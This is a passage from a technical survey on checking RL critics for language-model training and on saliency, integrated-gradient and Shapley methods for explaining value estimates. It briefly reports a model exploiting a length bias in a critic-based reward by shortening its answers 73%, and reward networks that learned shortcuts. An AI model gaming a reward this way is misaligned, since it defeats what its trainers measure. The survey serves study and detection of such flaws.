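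The paper's proposed method, also called VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates each value from nine continuations. These estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time. They also identified the best of the five steps with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough to tell apart. The estimates within 0.05 were probably mostly for states where the outcome was nearly settled, because nine continuations can't give an estimate that close to a reference of 0.5. The nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

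Better values also improved training. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, and VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates on DeepSeekMath 7B and nine times fewer on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Sampling the continuations made each update up to two times slower on the larger model and up to five times slower on the smaller one, but the total time was still 1.5 times shorter on the larger model and 3 times shorter on the smaller one.

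### High explained variance without knowledge of steps

A critic can have high explained variance and still be unable to compare steps if its values mostly reflect how hard each question is. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a test set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Suppose also that a critic gives 0.9 to every partial answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every partial answer to a hard one, regardless of its content.

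Half of all answers are correct, so the returns have a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Within each group of questions, the variance that remains is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The explained variance is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64$$

This critic gives all five possible next steps the same value, so it can only guess which is best.

VinePPO's explained variance compares the critic with Monte Carlo references instead of single returns, which makes the example's score even higher. Before the model starts writing, the critic's values are exactly right and its score is 1. As an answer develops, its true value moves toward 0 or 1 while the critic's estimate doesn't change, and the score falls to 0.64 by the time the outcome is settled. A critic can therefore score between 0.7 and 0.9 without having learned anything about steps. This explains how a critic can have high explained variance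 and still choose between steps almost at random. It doesn't prove that the critics in VinePPO had learned nothing about steps, because the result depends on how widely the questions varied in difficulty.

The example may also explain the paper's finding that the PPO critic's error grew as answers got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones. In the example, the average absolute error also grows, from 0 at the question to 0.18 once the outcome is settled, even though the critic has memorised nothing.

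### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

A critic is worth using only if it estimates values better than GRPO's group average. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the State Value Estimation Benchmark to make this comparison. The benchmark contains about 5,000 partial answers to roughly 1,000 maths problems, each with a reference value estimated from 20 continuations.

The team froze the model that generated the answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained PPO critics on 40 answers per problem. They tested one critic on data it had not been trained on, as in the first pass through a training set, and another on its own training data, as in later passes. They trained the critics in the table with $\lambda = 1$.

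| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average of 40 answers to the same problem | 0.164 |
| PPO critic on unseen data | 0.161 |
| PPO critic on its training data | 0.152 |
| Numca | 0.136 |

Chen and colleagues do not consider the difference between 0.164 and 0.161 a measurable advantage. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's error on unseen data was 0.169, slightly higher than the group average's error. The critics' estimates also clustered tightly around the group averages, as they would if the critics had learned little beyond the difficulty of each problem.

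Each reference value comes from only 20 continuations, and the resulting noise raises the measured error of every method. Even a perfect critic would show an average error of up to about 0.09. The noise affects bad estimates less, since an estimate that is off by 0.3 still appears to be off by about 0.3. The benchmark therefore makes good and bad estimates look more alike than they are, and an error of 0.164 is not the distance from a perfect critic.

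The last row of the table shows that the 40 answers contained more information than the critics extracted. Numca, one of the paper's own methods, groups partial answers that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final results. For example, it scores an answer that has reached the intermediate result 12 by the success rate of all the answers that reached 12. The method works for maths but not for multiple-choice science questions, where numbers are rare. Numca's error on those questions was 0.217, against 0.215 for the group average and 0.198 for a PPO critic tested on its training data.

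### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing only answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Unlocking the Critic* does this with the AUC, the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example with easy and hard questions, the critic's AUC is 0.5 within any one question but 0.90 over all answers, because most correct answers belong to easy questions.

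The paper's critic comes from 800 steps of PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers took 1,024 answers to 128 problems, truncated them at various lengths, and measured how well the critic's values predicted the final results. At 256 tokens, the overall AUC was 0.958, but the critic was near chance at ranking answers to the same problem. The AUC within a problem rose to 0.60 at 1,024 tokens and 0.84 at 4,096. A rule that preferred shorter complete answers scored 0.583. So the critic did learn to tell promising attempts from unpromising ones, given enough text. This test is easier than VinePPO's because two attempts may differ in thousands of tokens, while VinePPO's five options differed in a single step.

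Explained variance was also more useful here. It rose from −32 at the start of training to about 0.55, and across nine saved copies of the critic its correlation with the AUC within problems was 0.91. An engineer can therefore use it to follow one critic's progress, but cannot tell from a single value what the critic has learned.

The critic ranked answers well, but its values were not probabilities. The cut-off that best separated correct from wrong answers ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across the nine copies, and a probability can't exceed 1. Among answers to the same problem with the same result, longer ones also tended to get lower values, with a correlation of −0.43. When the researchers used the raw value as the reward, the model exploited this and shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps.

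To prevent this, the researchers corrected the values for length and turned them into a reward of 0 or 1, using a cut-off fitted on 512 fresh answers. This reward agreed with the true result for 93.4% of those answers. A model trained on it averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for one trained on true results and 40.0% for the model both started from. The critic was much less useful on short fragments. When the researchers stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens during training, accuracy on the validation problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

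### Using the sign of explained variance

Explained variance can also tell a training program when to ignore its critic. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, compare the two baselines that PPO and GRPO subtract from each return, the critic's value and the group average. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, and $R$ the variance due to chance in the returns. If the critic's errors are independent of that chance, subtracting the critic's value leaves a variance of $P_A + R$, while subtracting a constant average leaves $P_B + R$. The explained variance is then

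$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{P_A + R}{P_B + R} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

The score is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do, which means the critic is a better baseline than the average. Randomness in the returns brings the score closer to 0 but can't change its sign.

EVPO computes this score separately for each question, over several answers to it, and uses the critic only if the score is positive. A critic can't raise its score by predicting only how difficult the question is, because the difficulty is the same for all of those answers. The critic that outputs only 0.9 or 0.1 has an explained variance of 0.64 over the whole test set but 0 within each question, so EVPO would switch to the group average. The score has to be computed on partial answers that have begun to differ, because all answers to a question share the same starting state.

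Pan and colleagues also tested whether a bad critic causes bad training. They added random noise to the output of a trained critic in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of slippery ice. The more noise they added, the worse the model did, until training collapsed. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance was low for about the first 150 steps. The model learned faster in both games when they replaced the critic's output with the group average early on, or trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand.

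The table shows the best success rates in validation on the two games, an online shopping task and competition maths.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.314 | 0.611 | 0.252 | 0.373 |
| GRPO | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.379 |
| EVPO | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.303 | 0.416 |

Critics clearly helped in the three tasks that involve a series of actions, which fits the view that they matter most when a single final reward follows many decisions. Each result rests on only 32 test questions with 16 attempts each, so the small differences in maths are uncertain. The theory uses the exact explained variance, but the program estimates it from a handful of answers and will sometimes get the sign wrong. Even so, a threshold of 0 worked better than thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

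### Giving the critic information that the model lacks

Predicting success can be as hard as solving the problem. To judge a half-filled sudoku grid, a critic has to work out whether the numbers so far fit a complete solution. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) makes this easier by giving the critic information that the model doesn't get, such as the solved grid.

The extra information doesn't bias the training updates as long as it doesn't depend on the token the model is about to choose. A fixed reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same question and their results. The rest of the answer the critic is evaluating doesn't meet it, because it depends on that token.

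The true value also stays the same in these cases, because showing the critic the solution doesn't change the model's chance of finishing a grid. An inspector can therefore use the same Monte Carlo references as for an ordinary critic, but must give the critic the same extra information during the test. If that information revealed something random about the environment that the text did not contain, the true value would change, and the reference runs would have to hold that fact fixed.

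Venkatraman and colleagues compared critics given extra information with ordinary ones on sudoku, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, which they ran with two group sizes. In all four experiments, the critics with extra information had higher explained variance, and the models trained with them earned more reward. The gain was largest on sudoku. In the program task, the critic saw only three other answers and their results, yet training with it did better than the group average, while training with an ordinary critic did slightly worse. All four experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model.

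The same paper describes TETHER, which mixes the two baselines instead of choosing between them:

$$b = (1 - \rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V_w(s)$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$ is the average result of the other answers to the question. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the returns best and uses a smoothed version of it for the next batch. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, and $\rho$ rises as the critic improves. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

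A critic can get a high $\rho$ just by estimating a question's difficulty more precisely than a small group of answers does, so a high $\rho$ doesn't show that the critic has learned about steps. When the success rate is 0.5, the average of three other answers has a standard error of 0.29. A critic that always output exactly 0.5 for that question would predict better, and the best $\rho$ would be 1.

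### Predicting whether a step helps or hurts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic's value rises and falls with the model's chance of success. They estimated that chance by sampling 128 continuations from each of nine points in an answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, and compared the direction of change between neighbouring points. In one answer, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. Its estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

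Over the whole test, a PPO critic for Qwen3-8B-Base got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is no better than guessing. Some of these errors are unavoidable because, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, most steps hardly change the chance of success. Where a step changes nothing, the direction of the measured difference is random, so no critic can predict it. The test also takes a lot of computation, with about 5.9 million continuations needed to compare two critics at five checkpoints.

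TPPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, makes the critic predict changes. By Bayes' rule, each new token $a_t$ changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the model then writes a token three times as common in successful answers as in failed ones, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises to 0.75. An ordinary critic computes the value at each token separately. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability. It still learns only from final results, and nothing guarantees that each number matches the true change.

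Wang and colleagues first compared the critics on a fixed model, using the same loss function for both. TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, and the ordinary critic 50.70%. Counting only changes larger than the estimated noise raised the figures to 53.94% and 51.14%. TPPO's advantage is real but small, and its critic still gets the direction wrong almost half the time.

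The trained models improved much more. Average accuracy on maths tests rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that these runs used $\lambda = 1$, so each token's advantage was the final reward minus the critic's value. A more accurate value makes that difference less noisy, even if the critic's values don't show which step caused a change. On answers to a separate maths competition, TPPO's values had a lower average error than PPO's at every position tested.

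### Deciding problem by problem when to trust the critic

With $\lambda = 1$, the final reward corrects many of the critic's mistakes. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on the critic to train a model to write mathematical proofs. The method samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, starting from part of an earlier attempt, and the critic scores the unfinished results. The model learns from these scores without completing the proofs, which can run to 50,000 tokens.

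Using the critic's value for a partial proof is safe only where the critic is accurate. The program checks this on each problem by comparing the critic's value with the average final score of 16 complete continuations. It starts to use the critic on a problem only once the critic's recent average error over all problems is low, its last error on that problem is below a stricter limit, and the model has solved the problem at least once. The program also keeps completing the proofs for a quarter of the approved problems to detect whether the critic gets worse.

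These checks seem to matter. The team tested a version of the method without the complete proofs on approved problems. When this version relied on the average error alone, without the check on individual problems, its test score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. With the check, it reached 15.33% at step 40. Scoring after every 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 also made the final results worse, perhaps because the differences between short continuations are small compared with the critic's errors. The full method reached 20.57%, against 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text.

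Wen and colleagues tested the critic on 256 approved problems. Its value for a partial proof was off by 0.211 on average. This is larger than any error in the State Value Estimation Benchmark's maths results, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Averaging the scores at the ends of the 16 continuations reduced the error to 0.065. However, the program uses the true score for any proof that ends within 10,000 tokens, and every proof did in 91 of the 256 groups. The error in those groups is therefore 0, so the average over the other 165 is about 0.10. Within those 165 groups, advantages based on the critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with advantages based on final scores. Even a perfect critic would not reach a correlation of 1, because the final scores are noisy too.

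### Explained variance after training has collapsed

A critic can appear to fit its targets while the model earns no reward. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with PPO on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code. Its test reward fell from 0.431 to 0.000, whereas training with GRPO raised it to 0.686. On a set of software repair tasks, PPO reduced the score from 0.146 to 0.000. These scores alone do not show that the critic caused the collapse. But the runs used $\lambda = 0.95$, and a critic trained on targets with that setting can keep a high explained variance through such a collapse.

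Suppose every answer now fails, but the critic still gives 0.8 to every partial answer to one question and 0.2 to every partial answer to another. At a token 100 steps before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ in the critic's training target, and the critic's own later estimates make up the rest. The targets are therefore 0.795 and 0.199, which the critic almost matches, so its explained variance at that token is above 0.99. Explained variance measured against the actual returns would be undefined, because the returns are all 0 and have no variance.

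### A sequence of checks

The early checks below are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Collect fresh answers.** Freeze the model and the critic, and sample about 32 answers to each of 100 questions that the critic has not trained on. Keep the temperature, length limit and any extra information that the critic had in training.
2. **Compare the critic with the question average.** Use the final results, not the critic's training targets. For each answer, compute the squared error of the critic's value at several points and that of the average result of the other 31 answers. If the critic does no better than the average, it has no demonstrated advantage over GRPO's baseline.
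3. **Rank answers within each question.** Compute the AUC at several lengths, such as 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and leave out questions that the model always or never solves. Where the AUC is near 0.5, don't use the critic to choose between partial answers.
4. **Measure the value error.** Pick about 100 partial answers at different stages and sample 256 continuations from each, or 25,600 in total. Report the error separately for early and late stages, next to the error that a perfect critic would show because of noise.
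5. **Test single steps.** Sample five next steps from the same partial answer, with 256 continuations after each, and see how often the critic picks the best. Leave out cases where the two best references are less than about 0.1 apart, because noise could decide the winner. Guessing gives 20%.
6. **Look for bias before using values as rewards.** Plot the average result against the critic's estimate, and check whether the estimate changes with length among answers to the same question with the same result. A model in training can exploit a bias that does little harm in a baseline.
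7. **Repeat the checks during training.** A critic that passed at step 100 may fail at step 500, because the model has changed. If the training method stops answers early, let it complete a fixed share of them so that there are always true results to compare with.

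## Finding which parts of the input move a value estimate

A critic can be accurate in every state an inspector tests and still base its estimates on the wrong thing, like the corridor critic that bases them on the darkness of the floor. To find out what an estimate depends on, an inspector changes the input, or calculates the effect of a change, and records how much the estimate moves. An attribution uses such changes to divide the estimate among the parts of the input. For a screen image, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map that is brightest over the most influential pixels.

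The methods differ in how they change the input, and they can disagree even about a very simple function. Suppose a submarine faces $a$ enemies worth $b$ points each, and a critic estimates the value as

$$F(a,b) = ab$$

With two enemies worth three points each, the estimate is 6. There are several ways to divide this 6 between the two inputs.

### The gradient

The simplest method computes the gradient of the value with respect to the input, $\partial V / \partial x_i$. This is the rate at which the estimate changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel.

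In a linear value function, the gradient is the feature's weight. In the submarine example, the estimate is the product $ab = 6$, so the gradient is $b = 3$ for the number of enemies and $a = 2$ for the points per enemy. An extra enemy would add 3 to the estimate, and an extra point per enemy would add 2, but these figures don't divide the estimate of 6 between the two inputs. To get contributions, people often multiply each gradient by its input, as one multiplies weight by feature in a linear function. That gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the enemies and $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the points. These add up to 12, twice the estimate, because the method credits each factor with the whole product.

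The gradient can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A Seaquest critic could behave like this if its estimate stopped rising once the oxygen tank was half full. With a full tank, the gradient map would be dark over the gauge, even though emptying the tank would lower the estimate.

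### Blurring part of the screen

Making a larger change to the input avoids the flat spots, where the gradient is near zero. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the network's outputs changed. They chose this method because gradient maps of Atari agents were hard to interpret. Following the gradient tends to produce images that could never appear in the game, whereas a blur only removes some of the information about where something is.

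For a frame $I$ and a position $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a soft round mask centred on $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The altered frame is therefore blurred near $(i,j)$ and unchanged elsewhere. The agents had both an actor and a critic, so each position gets two scores:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2 \qquad\qquad S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

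The vector $u$ holds the actor's raw scores for the actions, before the network turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed the saliency scores at every fifth pixel along each axis, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 by 80 frame. They drew the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

The policy and value maps often highlighted different places. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien while the agent was aiming, and the value map highlighted it after the shot, when a reward was coming. In Breakout, the value map highlighted almost nothing until the agent began to tunnel through the bricks. Within 20 frames it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Finding out what a critic depends on therefore requires the value map, because a policy map of the same frame may not show it.

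Squaring the difference hides whether a blur raised or lowered the estimate, so an inspector may prefer to keep the sign. These agents also remembered earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. In Pong, the maps were almost dark over the approaching ball. The paper's explanation is that the ball moves predictably, so the agent hardly needs to look at it. A dark region can therefore mean that the network already has the information from elsewhere.

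The same problem arises within one frame. If the number of missing bricks and the displayed score both indicate progress, a critic might estimate value from either one alone, and blurring one at a time would show no effect. The opposite happens in the submarine example, where removing the enemies or the points alone lowers the estimate by 6, so the two effects again add up to 12.

### Integrated gradients

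Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method whose attributions always add up correctly. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black screen. The input moves from one to the other along a straight line:

$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

As $\alpha$ increases, each input $x_i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

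$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change on the left and one term per input on the right:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each term on the right is the integrated gradient of one component of the input. The equation is the sum property, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

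In the submarine example, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,3)$ passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for the enemies is $b = 3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 along the line, so their attribution is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient for the points is $a = 2\alpha$, which averages 1, so their attribution is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The two attributions add up to 6. The method also works for the flat function above, whose gradient between 0 and 2 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output.

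Two networks with the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients, even if they compute that output differently. Attribution to the input therefore avoids the ambiguity of hidden features, which arises because many sets of features can produce the same values.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and they recommend checking that the inputs' shares add up to the change in the estimate. With 20 points, their formula gives each input in the submarine example 3.15, for a total of 6.3 instead of 6, which is 5% too high. A correct total shows that the calculation worked, but not that it split the change correctly between the inputs, since shares of 6 and 0 would also add up to 6.

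### How the baseline or blur changes the answer

The attributions depend on the baseline. If we start from one enemy worth one point, the value rises by 5, from 1 to 6, with 2 attributed to the number of enemies and 3 to the points per enemy. If we start from no enemies worth three points each, only the number of enemies changes along the line, so the whole rise of 6 is attributed to it.

| Method | Enemies | Points per enemy | Sum |
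|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Setting one input to 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last three rows are all correct, because each explains the difference from a different baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. That suits a network that recognises objects, but a critic won't necessarily give a black screen a value of 0. If it gives a black screen 4 and the current frame 10, the attributions explain only the difference of 6.

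A black baseline also gives every black pixel zero attribution, because each attribution has a factor of $x_i - x_i'$. The tunnel in Breakout is a gap in the bricks that shows the black background, so its pixels would get zero attribution even if the critic depended on the tunnel. An inspector could instead use an earlier frame as the baseline to see which pixels account for the change in value since then.

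Blurring can also miss information that the critic uses. It changes almost nothing in an area of even colour, so in the corridor whose floor gradually darkens, a small blur would barely affect the output of a critic that measured darkness. Covering the area with a grey square would change the darkness, but it would also add edges that the network might respond to as if they were an object. Comparing maps made with at least two kinds of alteration is therefore useful, and any feature that appears in only one map is suspect.

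### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features of the state. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the estimate, and averages these changes over every possible order. If $v(C)$ is the estimate when only the features in the set $C$ are known, and there are $n$ features in all, the share of feature $i$ is

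$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. If unknown inputs count as 0 in the submarine example, whichever input comes first adds nothing and the second adds 6. Each comes second in half of the orderings, so both get 3. This agrees with integrated gradients, but the methods can differ. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input.

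A trained critic can't run with some of its inputs missing, which makes it hard to decide what $v(C)$ should be. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average the critic's estimates over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. In their grid example, an agent always walks north to a goal and is equally often in each of four squares. The two squares in the row nearer the goal have a value of 9, and the two in the farther row have a value of 8. The estimate is 8.5 when neither the row nor the column is known. For a square in the farther row, knowing the row changes the estimate to 8 and knowing the column doesn't change it, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5 and the column's is 0.

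However, the agent would walk north and collect 8 even if it couldn't see its row, so the −0.5 explains the prediction but not the agent's success. In the noughts and crosses example, a perfect agent plays a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every value is 0. All nine squares therefore get an attribution of 0, even the two holding the marks that force the agent to block.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compute separate attributions for the agent's behaviour, its actual return and the predicted return. The same feature can have attributions with opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue raises the actual return because it helps the agent choose its next guess. But it lowers the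 predicted return because two codes are still possible, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

Averaging over matching states can mislead anyone who wants to know which inputs the critic uses, because it can give credit to an input the critic doesn't use. Suppose the corridor critic uses only distance, and the agent visits all three cells equally often. The average value is 0.903, and cell 3 has a value of 1. The floor's darkness also identifies the cell, so learning either the darkness or the distance alone raises the estimate to 1. Each input therefore gets half the credit for the increase, or 0.048.

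The alternative is to fill in unknown features from randomly chosen visited states, whether or not those values fit the known features. The distance then gets the full 0.097 and the darkness 0. But this requires running the critic on impossible states, such as cell 3 with a pale floor, where its output may mean little, so Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states. Both methods are needed for the corridor, because matching states show what information predicts the value, while random filling shows what the network responds to.

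### Shapley values for larger agents

Computing exact Shapley values requires an estimate for every subset of features, which means 65,536 estimates for 16 features. Beechey and colleagues treat a 16-square game of Minesweeper as about the limit of exact computation, so a screen with thousands of pixels is far too large.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks to approximate Shapley values. The first learns to predict the critic's estimate from states with randomly hidden features. Several states look alike once features are hidden, so the network learns the average of the critic's estimates for them, which is the $v(C)$ used to calculate Shapley values. The second network outputs the Shapley values of all features at once, and the program then shifts them equally so that they add up correctly. Both networks can keep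 training as the agent's policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the best possible networks would give exact values, but real networks have errors, so the explanation of the critic depends on how accurate the two other networks are.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) instead reduces the number of features, compressing Atari frames into 16 learned features and computing Shapley values for those. It explains the policy's choice of action, not a value estimate, though the same calculation would work for a critic. The 16 features have no names, so someone still has to work out what a high-scoring feature represents. The next section follows an attribution from a hidden layer whose features researchers did name.

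### Testing whether a map reflects the network

A map can look convincing even when it depends little on the network. One way to check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraw the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied this check to five methods that alter the input, using DQN agents on four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game. The blur method depended less on the output layer than a similar method that covers patches of the screen, possibly because it sums the changes in all the action scores, and random weights may leave that sum much the same. A value map tracks a single number, so it might not share this weakness.

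Huber and colleagues' second test starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should soon approach its original level. They ran the test separately for the Q-value, as a measure of the state's value, and for the advantage of the chosen action. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two, so a method that works for actions may work badly for values. The result also depends on what covers the pixels, so they used both black and random noise.

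### Testing the explanation

Even a saliency map that reflects the network perfectly shows only where the network is sensitive, but people usually try to explain why as well. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collects 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 deep reinforcement learning papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

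Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them change the game itself instead of painting over pixels. In Breakout, maps were bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways should shift the bright region too. But the brightness faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not produce a mirrored map. The original map may still have been correct, because the agent may respond to a gap in one familiar place without recognising tunnels in general.

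In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. Researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All of these changes affected how much reward the agent earned, and the random numbers and resets clearly reduced it. The brightness over the score stayed nearly the same, so the maps did not show which changes would lower the agent's reward.

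The third explanation was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach the player, because the agent monitors for collisions. The researchers got this impression from viewing the maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship. For one enemy, the correlation between distance and brightness was −0.28. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.03.

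These experiments measured brightness and reward, but the same kind of test works for a critic's value estimates. *Graying the black box* suggested that a DQN agent's estimates in Breakout depend on the score display, which is one of the untested claims in the survey. After the agent clears the first wall, an identical one appears, but with a different score on the display. An inspector could compare the estimates for the two walls with the ball and paddle in the same places, and any difference would have to come from the score.

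### Two reward networks that learned shortcuts

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) show in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* how a saliency map can lead to an explanation that holds up when tested. They studied reward networks, which predict the reward for a single step. The same methods apply to value networks, but the results don't show that value networks take the same shortcuts.

In one grid game, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which is placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent covers the goal when it arrives. A network learned to predict the reward from two images, one from before each step and one from after. To compute the reward as the game does, the network would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent stands there in the second. But the gradient of its prediction was large only for the second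 image. The researchers therefore guessed that the network used a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

They tested the guess with hand-made images that never occur in the game:

| Altered input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Below 0 |

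The first two results match the guess. The third refines it, since the network seems to subtract something for each visible goal. The network's predictions were nearly always right in the original game, so testing their accuracy there would not have exposed the rule.

In Seaquest, blur maps showed that another reward network depended mainly on the score display, which changes when the agent earns a reward. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help predict the reward, and that game's network depended on the ball instead. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier and the Breakout predictions stayed the same, consistent with the maps. Agents trained on altered rewards sometimes still behaved well, for reasons covered in the later section on an agent's aims.

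The best defence of saliency maps is that they suggest hypotheses with little effort. Michaud and colleagues describe hand-made inputs as more informative but slower to build, and without a map they would not have known which ones to build. Atrey and colleagues also recommend maps for exploration. Greydanus and colleagues give two examples. In the first, they trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that revealed an expert's next move. These agents played no differently from the others, but their maps highlighted the extra pixels. Thirty-one students watched videos of both kinds of agent and judged which was more robust. The share who picked the agent trained without the extra pixels rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps. In the second example, the maps for Ms. Pac-Man did not highlight the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing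 when a ghost caught it.

### From a map to a checked prediction

To inspect a Seaquest critic, one might first compute value maps for a few hundred frames, keeping the sign of each change in the value estimate. Suppose the maps are bright over the oxygen gauge whenever the tank is low.

The next step is to form a hypothesis specific enough that it could turn out to be false, rather than a vague one such as "the critic pays attention to oxygen." One such hypothesis is that the critic's estimate depends on the length of the oxygen bar, so it will fall as the bar gets shorter, and fall further when the submarine is deep. A competing hypothesis is that any unusual pixels in that part of the screen change the estimate.

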